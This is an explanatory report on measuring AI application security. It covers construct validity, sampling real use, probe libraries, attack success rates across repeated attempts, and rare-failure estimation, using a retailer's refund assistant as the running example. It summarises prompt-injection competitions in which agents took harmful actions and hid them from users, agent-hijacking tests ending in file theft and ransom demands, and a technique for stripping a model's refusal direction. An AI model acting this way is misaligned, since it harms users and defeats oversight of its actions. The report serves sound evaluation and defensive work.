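Measuring *d* directly requires systems with known weaknesses. Doupé and colleagues could do this for web scanners because they had planted WackoPicko's flaws themselves. For AI applications, the result would depend heavily on who chose the planted weaknesses, since there is no complete list to sample fairly from. Detection power measured on one assistant may not carry over to another with different tools, and it probably falls as the published probes age.

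The tester can at least copy the retailer's assistant, delete the refund rules from the copy's system prompt, and check whether the scan detects the weakness. This would not give a trustworthy *d* for weaknesses that arise naturally. But if the scan finds nothing wrong with an assistant that has no refund rules, the retailer should have very little confidence in a clean result on the real one.

### Whether the test measures what its name says

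A scan can also be very good at detecting something other than what the retailer cares about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is labelled as measuring. If a report has a line labelled "unauthorised refunds" but the detector only searches replies for the words "refund issued", that line has low construct validity, however many prompts the scan sent.

*Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* offers a way to write down what an attack success rate is supposed to estimate. The tester specifies a success criterion *s*, which settles what really counts as a failure, a distribution *D* of harmful requests, and conditions *C*, such as the attacker's resources. For a single attempt, the quantity of interest is then

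*α* = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1]

where *P* is a request drawn from *D* and *R* is the system's response under *C*. A scan computes the share of its own prompts for which a judge *J*, the detector, marked the response as a success. This is a good estimate of *α* only if *J* mostly agrees with *s* and the prompts resemble *D*.

For the retailer, *s* depends on whether a refund broke the written returns policy, while *J* may be a language model that is given only the chat. A definition can also be precise without being sensible. The paper's example is a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any detector could apply this rule perfectly, but it has nothing to do with safety.

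Construct validity is often a problem in academic tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The review covered research benchmarks up to 2024, not commercial scans, but scan vendors probably don't do much better without peer reviewers.

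One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Stock attack prompts may have a similar bias. Security researchers wrote many of them to defeat a chatbot's general safety training, and someone trying to get a refund on worn shoes probably writes quite differently.

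### What official guidance asks evaluators to specify

NIST's draft guidance on such matters, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It appears not to have published a final version by early December. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

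*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the main practices, which are voluntary. Evaluators should document how they intend to use the results and which capability or other construct they want to assess. For each benchmark, they should record what it measures and whether that is the construct itself or a proxy. They should design the procedure with real use in mind, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test's intended scope.

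The point about proxies may be the most useful one for the retailer. A scan with stock prompts is at best a proxy for testing whether the application will issue unauthorised refunds, and a vendor who followed the draft would have to say so in the report.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should make repeated runs of each test item a basic requirement. It objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. With a single run, an evaluator cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks, which a developer can fix, from one that fails on different tasks each time.

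They also argue for releasing transcripts, because overall scores don't show which rules an agent broke. When they checked transcripts from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of failure across all the models, so the retailer seems right to worry about refunds.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, issued its own best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on AI 800-2 and links to the initial draft. It tells evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim from the results. It also warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score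 instead of what they want to know.

However, the network's advice does not cover red-team testing, tests of agents, tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. The support assistant is an agent, the vendor's scan is red-team testing, and the retailer's difficulty is how to interpret the result. The retailer can still use the advice on defining the claim, but will need other guidance for the scan.

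### The retailer's claim, filled in

Published results often lack the details a reader would need to check them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature (which controls how random the replies are), was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outside parties reported on the same thing, the outside parties provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none.

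The retailer can avoid this by writing the details down before the test. Suppose it wants to claim that unauthorised refunds are rare in ordinary use. A completed template might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Support assistant 4.2, with the underlying model fixed at one dated release |
| Configuration | System prompt, returns policy and help pages as of 1 December 2026; refund tool and filters on; temperature 0.7 |
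| Failure definition | The payment system records a refund that the written returns policy does not allow |
| Input source | 3,000 customer requests drawn at random from November 2026, with a language model playing the customer on a test copy of the shop |
| Runs | One conversation per request; all 3,000 count, and nobody may repeat a conversation because of its result |
| Detector | A script checks every refund against the order record and the policy; two employees review everything it flags and a random 200 conversations that it does not |
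| Confidence | A 95% upper confidence bound below 1 in 1,000, which requires no failures at all in the 3,000 conversations |
| Date | Tests from 7 to 11 December 2026 |

If the test finds no failures, the retailer can write: "In tests from 7 to 11 December 2026, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations like November's led version 4.2, configured as listed, to issue a refund that our policy does not allow." This claim is more specific than "certified safe", so an employee could compare it with December's refunds and find out if it was wrong.

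The failure definition works only because the retailer lets the tester see the test shop's payment records. A tester who could see only the chat window would have to define a failure as the assistant saying it has issued a refund. That measures something different, so the claim would have to be worded differently. The leak of one customer's data to another also needs its own template, with its own definition and detector.

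At a million conversations a month, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still allow almost a thousand wrong refunds a month. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. November's customers were presumably mostly honest, so even 30,000 of their requests would be poor evidence about what a determined fraudster could get.

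## Choosing the inputs: real use, probe libraries and attackers

The retailer's template takes its 3,000 requests from November's conversations. The tester could instead use a library of prepared attacks, or hire somebody to try to cheat the assistant out of money. Even with the same assistant, detector and number of tests, the first choice leads to a failure rate, the second to a statement about known weaknesses, and the third to a report of what one attacker achieved.

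### Sampling real use

An operational profile is the distribution of inputs that a system receives in actual use. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, particularly the work of John Musa. Musa (1999) defines the profile as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In his example, a telephone service called Fone Follower, answered voice calls for subscribers without a pager make up 18% of the work, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%, with other functions making up the rest. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* calls each item in the profile an operation, meaning a major task that returns control to the system when complete.

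For the support assistant, the profile might be 60% questions about delivery, 20% questions about the returns policy, 12% order lookups and 8% refund requests. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about 240 refund requests.

The tester can sometimes support a stronger claim by sampling one operation more heavily. Suppose the code keeps the refund tool switched off until a customer chooses "refund" from a menu, so no other conversation can end in a refund. The tester can then draw all 3,000 conversations from the refund requests. If none fails, the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refund requests lead to an unauthorised refund. Refund requests are 8% of all conversations, so this means fewer than 1 in 12,500 conversations overall. A plain random sample would need more than 30,000 conversations to support the same claim.

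However, the claim now depends on the 8%. If refund requests rise to 16% of conversations after Christmas, the same test supports only 1 in 6,250. The profile can also change within an operation, for example when the retailer starts selling furniture and customers ask for refunds on damaged wardrobes. Using a language model to play the customers adds another uncertainty, because it may be more patient or write more clearly than real people.

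A random sample also includes dishonest customers only in proportion to their share of conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations involves a fraudster, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including none.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Whether to sample real requests at random or write ones likely to fail depends on what the test is for. Random sampling can look wasteful, because most of the 3,000 customers only want to know where their parcel is, and an experienced tester could quickly write fifty requests that are much more likely to go wrong. Software engineers were arguing about this choice long before language models.

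Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, examined the main systematic alternative, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few from each. This works perfectly if every class is homogeneous, meaning its inputs either all succeed or all fail, because one test then shows the result for the whole class. But to know that the classes are homogeneous, the tester would need something close to a proof that the program is correct, and the tests would then add nothing. In practice, most classes are mixed. For example, the assistant may refuse one polite request for a late refund and grant the next because the customer mentions a funeral.

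Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find failures from testing to gain confidence. A tester looking for failures should use peculiar inputs, even though they don't represent daily use. Gaining confidence takes a great many inputs that are representative, because these may seldom cause a failure. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester must run about 4.6 million inputs from the operational profile without a failure. A test with one input from each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. According to Hamlet and Taylor, no clever choice of classes makes up for this difference.

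They still recommend dividing up the inputs to find faults, and consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up in a random sample. They also suggest "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to fail, such as code written by the least experienced programmer or a routine changed late in the design. For the assistant, that might mean testing a refund rule the vendor rewrote last week.

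Such tests lose most of their value as evidence once developers have fixed the faults they exposed. If a vendor runs a scan, fixes the faults it finds and repeats the scan until every probe passes, the final report shows mainly that the fixes worked on those probes.

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) asked how reliable a program is after developers have fixed every fault the tests found. They distinguish debug testing, which searches for faults, from operational testing, which samples from the operational profile. In one example, a program has six faults. One causes a failure in 1% of uses and the other five in 0.1% each, so the program fails in 1.5% of uses. The developers can run six tests and want to reduce the failure rate to 1% or less, which requires finding either the 1% fault or all five of the others.

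In operational testing, any of the six tests could hit the big fault. In debug testing, the tester aims one test at each fault. The test aimed at the big fault has only a 1% chance of hitting it, but the tester has good intuition about the five small faults. The table shows the results when each test aimed at a small fault has a 70% or a 50% chance of finding it.

| Method | Chance of finding at least one fault | Average failure rate after fixes | Chance of reaching 1% or less |
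|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 1.44% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, 70% per small fault | 99.8% | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% per small fault | 96.9% | 1.24% | 4.1% |

If debug testing has a 50% chance of finding each small fault, it almost always finds at least one fault and usually leaves the program better than operational testing would. But it is less likely to reach the target, because it is unlikely to find all five small faults and usually misses the big one. If it were certain to find every small fault, it would reach the target every time.

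Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. Their model assumes that an input always gives the same result and that every fix is perfect, and neither is true of a language model application. They also measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, but the retailer might prefer a hundred wrong refunds to one leaked home address.

Their main conclusion doesn't depend on these details. Debug testing may improve a system more than operational testing does, but it cannot show how reliable the system has become, because its failure rate depends on which inputs the tester chose, and customers will send a different mix.

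### Probe libraries

A scan with a probe library is debug testing in this sense, and what it can show depends on how the library produces its prompts. A fixed list is useful for checking a repair, because new prompts can't explain a change in the result, but developers can train against the list. A generated probe is harder to train against because it writes new prompts for each scan, from templates or with a language model. However, a change in the result may then come from the new prompts rather than from the system under test. With adaptive probes such as garak's, the results also depend on how good the attacking model is and how many turns it gets, so a report that omits these details is hard to interpret.

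Probe results can depend heavily on where the prompts came from. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public competition and ran them again on all thirteen competing models and two others. Of these, 44 had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have scored perfectly on a library of only the Qwen attacks, although participants had broken it about sixty times.

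To test whether an application follows its own rules, testers have to write probes based on those rules. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a way to do this, using the example of an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. It lists six categories of risk, including factual errors, privacy leaks and advice outside the assistant's purpose, and treats each as a separate test objective. An assistant that exists to explain the software should decline a request for a diagnosis even if it would get the diagnosis right, and a general-purpose probe would not check for that. The framework also treats instability after updates as a separate risk.

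The retailer could go through its returns policy rule by rule and write requests on both sides of each limit. If the policy allows returns for 30 days, one request would come on day 29 and another on day 31. The permitted requests matter because an assistant that refuses everybody would otherwise pass. Fifteen rules with ten phrasings on each side give 300 probes. If the assistant handles them all correctly, the retailer has good evidence that the assistant can apply these rules to requests in ordinary wording. The retailer still can't estimate how often the assistant fails its customers, because it didn't sample the probes from their messages.

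Singapore has promoted this kind of testing for whole applications. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that deployers should not expect ready-made test data to fit their application. The Authority also drafted a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, which covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

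Results for a bare model can lead a deployer to overestimate or underestimate the application's risk, since a filter may catch the model's harmful replies and faults elsewhere in the application may cause new ones. The retailer therefore needs to test the assistant in the form its customers will use.

### Pass rates and failure rates

Suppose the retailer's library contains two families of probes. In one, the user asks for a refund after the deadline, and the assistant passes 99% of the time. In the other, the user asks for a refund on someone else's order, and the assistant passes only 60% of the time. If both families have the same number of probes, the overall pass rate is 79.5%. If there are nine late-return probes for every probe about someone else's order, it is 95.1%, although the assistant hasn't changed. A vendor could raise the figure further by adding more probes that the assistant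 already handles well.

Neither pass rate shows how often the assistant fails in real use. Suppose that of a million conversations a month, 1,000 resemble the late-return probes and 100 resemble the probes about other people's orders. The first group would produce about 10 wrong refunds and the second about 40. That is 50 a month, or 1 in 20,000 conversations, while the two overall pass rates imply failure rates of 20.5% and 4.9%. Four fifths of the wrong refunds would come from conversations like the probes about other people's orders, which make up only a tenth of the probes in the 95.1% version.

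The report should therefore give each family's result separately, with the number of prompts. The retailer can then weight the results by its own operational profile, as in this calculation. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on how closely the probes resemble real conversations, and those in a stock library may resemble them only slightly.

### Comparing attack success rates

People use attack success rates to compare products, or two versions of one product. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* sets out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good estimate of its quantity. The paper finds that well-known published comparisons fail one or both.

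In one comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their attack method and 31% for an established one. But the established method got one reply per request, while the new method got 392 and counted as a success if any of them worked. If a request works just 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that it works at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could account for much of the difference. In the paper's own test, repeating plain, unaltered requests 50 times on one model, at a setting that makes replies very random, gave a success rate of 83%. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success credited to sophisticated methods came from repeated tries.

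The prompts can also fail to test what they are supposed to. One study's 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. According to the paper, only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A model that answers the other nine may simply be helpful.

Errors by the judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On system A, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failed attacks, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The 46% and 60% figures come from a similar example in the paper, which recommends checking the judge separately on each system.

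If one vendor reports an attack success rate of 4% and another 9%, the retailer should ask whether the vendors used the same requests, allowed the same number of tries and checked the judge on both products. Running more tests would not fix a mismatch in any of these. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this problem for rare failures and tries to identify which gaps in the evidence more data can close.

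### Claims indexed by effort

Even a perfectly measured average says little about an attacker, because attackers choose their inputs. Let *w*(*x*) be the share of conversations in which a customer sends input *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be its elicitation probability, the chance that this input produces the failure on a single run. The failure rate in use is then

Σ *w*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

summed over all inputs. An attacker who knows the best input succeeds with probability

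max *p*(*x*)

The sum can be tiny while the maximum is close to 1. Suppose a certain wording obtains a refund nine times out of ten, but only one customer in ten million types it by chance. The retailer loses about one refund a year to it in ordinary use, but a fraudster who knows the wording can use it on every attempt and will usually succeed.

Fraudsters do not start out knowing the best input, so a useful claim includes how much effort testers spent searching without finding an input that worked. Effort includes the number of attempts, the hours spent, the testers' skill and the access they had. Common Criteria evaluators already rate attacks roughly this way. The retailer's claim might read: "In December 2026, two testers with three years' experience of attacking AI agents spent 40 hours and 1,900 conversations on version 4.2. They had ordinary customer accounts and knew the returns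 policy but not the system prompt. They obtained no refund that the policy forbids."

A comparison would make this claim more informative. If the same testers had needed only three hours to get a wrong refund from October's version, the retailer would know that the testers could find a failure and that the assistant had probably become harder to exploit.

Real attackers may also put in far more effort in total than went into the test. If a thousand people each spend an hour trying to get free shoes, that is 25 times the hours spent on the test, and only one of them has to succeed and post the method online.

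### Results by number of attempts

Some AI companies now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic did so in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The test came from the security firm Gray Swan and covered indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time with 15 attempts.

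The ranking of models can depend on the test. On the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate with 15 attempts was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the reverse order in Anthropic's own tests of agents that use a web browser, where attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 3.7% on Opus 5 without additional safeguards.

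No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios once Anthropic switched on Auto Mode, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. This is an impressive result for the combined system, but it would not apply to a retailer that used the model without those safeguards. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios.

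Readers of a system card need to know which configuration each figure describes. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two products that have the same model weights but different safeguards, and it states which product each evaluation used.

Fifteen attempts is also very few for a real attacker. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on thirteen models over three weeks, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and let the participant control one piece of the material the agent would read. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final reply. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, so the judges did not have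 to rely on the agent's own account.

All thirteen models failed at least some of the time. The table shows how much the figures for the most and least resistant models depend on what one counts.

| What is counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | 1–3% | About 16% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
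| Successes when the 2,679 collected attacks were run again | 2.5% | 45% |

For the retailer, the second row is more relevant than the first, because a wrong refund costs the same whether or not the assistant discloses it. The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts.

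Successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ways to succeed. Some of this growth came from participants reusing attacks that had already worked, so it does not mean that they kept discovering new weaknesses at the same rate.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But "upper bound" seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker with more time or a larger reward might do better. Participants also chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

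The competition also shows how quickly the effort needed for an attack can fall. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The first success may have taken this person many hours, but anyone with a copy could have repeated it in minutes. A claim that a successful attack takes at least 40 hours can therefore become false as soon as someone publishes a working one.

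*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with attack success rates near 100% across a range of models and scenarios. Agents did not necessarily become ten or a hundred times safer between the competitions, because a rate near 100% is much easier to reach if it counts goals that somebody eventually achieved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% and 100%, for example, come from the same competition. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found that defences that passed fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

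In 2025, Microsoft's red team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. Like garak's developers, it warned against treating red teaming as benchmarking. Automation helped the team test more widely, but people still had to judge what counts as harm in a particular setting. The team also found that simple methods often work and that old flaws persist. One AI application was vulnerable because it used an outdated video-processing component, the kind of fault a conventional scanner looks for.

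Microsoft's team does not expect anyone to finish securing an AI system. It suggests trying to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain, and the retailer can interpret its 40 hours in those terms. At $100 an hour, that much skilled work costs $4,000, far more than a single $40 refund. But if the attacker finds a method that works repeatedly, the first hundred refunds cover the cost and every later one is profit. A limit on refunds per customer, enforced in ordinary code, could therefore deter this attacker as much as a considerably more resistant model would.

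## Repeating each test when outputs vary

A fraudster who is refused can resend the same message and may get a different reply, so a tester has to repeat probes too. The number of repeats a probe needs depends on why replies vary and how rare a failure the retailer wants to catch.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar cause of varying outputs is the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely next tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same reply every time.

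In practice, setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's outputs repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when prompted with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

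The underlying cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, it computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to the huge number, but it computes 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

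Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A tester who reaches the assistant through a chat window can't switch them on, and often can't set the temperature either. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) do not let users set the temperature.

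Most of the retailer's problem would remain even if the assistant were perfectly repeatable. Each exact message would either always fail or never fail, and one run would show which. But the same message with an extra comma would be a new input with its own fixed result, so a fraudster could try a thousand small variations instead of sending one message a thousand times.

The rest of the application also adds variation. The search may retrieve a different help page after an update. The order-lookup tool may time out, and the assistant may then guess. An earlier refusal in the conversation may make another more likely, or a long argument may make one less likely. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, point out that the test equipment also varies, through its retry and timeout rules and its scoring. If the detector is a language model, it may give different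 verdicts on the same reply. The tester can measure this scoring variation separately by saving some replies and scoring each several times.

Different providers may also serve the same model with different settings, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, so a report should name the provider as well as the model.

For repeats to count as separate runs, the tester should open a new conversation and restore the test shop to the same state each time. The tester should also turn off any cache of earlier answers, because repeated copies of one cached reply count as only a single run.

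### The chance of seeing a failure

An input with elicitation probability *p* passes a single run with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, *k* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose an application issues a wrong refund 1% of the time when it receives a particular message. A single run of that test passes 99% of the time. With 100 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it takes 299 runs to raise that chance to 95%. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates *p*.

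| Elicitation probability | Chance that 5 runs reveal the failure | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 29,956 |

For small *p*, the number of runs is close to 3/*p*. Five runs, garak's default, will usually catch a message that works half the time and usually miss one that works 1% of the time.

The formula also shows how many runs it takes to check a fix. If an attack used to work on one run in fifty, it would fail ten times in a row 82% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. The tester needs to see 149 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

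How much a single run misses depends on what the tester is looking for. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on harmful prompts, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a refusal on some runs and compliance on others. Yet a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time, ranging from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. That is good enough for many purposes, but perhaps not for the retailer's. If the combined verdict follows the majority of runs, a prompt that gets compliance once in a hundred tries counts as safe, and a single run will nearly always give the same verdict.

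### Ten thousand answers to each question

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which each request was repeated thousands of times. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, including one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The requests were plain, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). The researchers put them to five fairly small open models, all trained to refuse them. They collected one answer per request at temperature zero, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1. A model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

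| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, 1 answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five requests out of 313, and 74.0% is about 232. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 answers per request. A buyer who compared the two on a few answers each could have picked the one that does worse when someone keeps retrying.

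The rise probably looks somewhat steeper than repetition alone would make it, for two reasons. The single answers were generated at temperature 0 and the 10,000 at temperature 1, which allows less likely answers. The judge also graded 10,000 answers per request, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of the requests would show at least one false hit.

However, the results for Olmo suggest that the judge was much more accurate than that. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one Olmo answer in 50,000, because a higher rate would have pushed the last figure in the table above 17.9%. At that rate, false hits would account for only a small part of Llama's 74.0%, unless Llama's writing style makes the judge err more often. All five models are also small by current standards, and the researchers tested them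 without the filters that a commercial application would normally have.

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to make them more effective as attacks. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests about biosecurity, which left 309. Ordinary rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a paraphrase that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

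Testing one wording very thoroughly can miss harmful answers that a few runs of each paraphrase would reveal. In this comparison, ten thousand runs of the original question would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, while ten runs of each of the 25 paraphrases, 250 runs in all, would have had at least an 88% chance. The example shows the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases, so most rewordings will make less difference.

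### A shortcut that needs the model's weights

A tester would need tens of thousands of ordinary runs to estimate a probability of one in 10,000 with any precision. Angell and colleagues needed only about 500 because they used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. It involves sampling from a version of the model that fails often, then correcting for how much more likely failures are in that version than in the real model.

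The researchers first build the unsafe version of the model. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), and subtract one set's average from the other's to get a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the original finish the answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

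The next step is to draw *k* answers from the unsafe version and compute

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge finds answer *x* harmful and 0 if not, *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the ratio *P*/*Q* averages 0.00025 for them. The estimate is 400 × 0.00025 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who drew 1,000 answers from the original model would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

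The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They can also be used in forecasts for larger deployments. So far, the method covers only single questions to models without a separate reasoning step, but the researchers outline how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations.

A purely black-box tester cannot use this method. Building the unsafe version requires the model's weights, and the correction requires the probability that the original model assigns to a particular text. The retailer's chat window provides neither. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could do the calculation, but one that rents a closed model from another company usually could not. An outside tester has to rely on ordinary repetition, which takes about 3/*p* runs.

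### Repeated attacks on agents

The same formula applies to an attacker who can easily retry. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that later wrote AI 800-2, measured the effect of repeated attempts on agents in January 2025. Hijacking is another name for indirect prompt injection. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that ETH Zurich developed.

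The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

If every attack had a 57% chance of working per attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The actual figure implies that about a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times, so the attacks must have differed greatly in how likely they were to work. Even those that always failed may have had some chance of working, since an attack that works on one attempt in twenty fails 25 times in a row 28% of the time.

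The July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 show the same pattern at far lower success rates. The success rate with 15 attempts was 2.0%, below the roughly 3% that the single-attempt rate would imply if every attack were equally likely to succeed. Retrying helps far more with attacks that sometimes work than with those that never do, so the average success rate for one attempt can't predict the rate for many.

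Repeating attacks also helped CAISI less than writing better ones did. In one of the simulated workplaces, attacks written specifically for this model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best older attack.

### More inputs or more repeats

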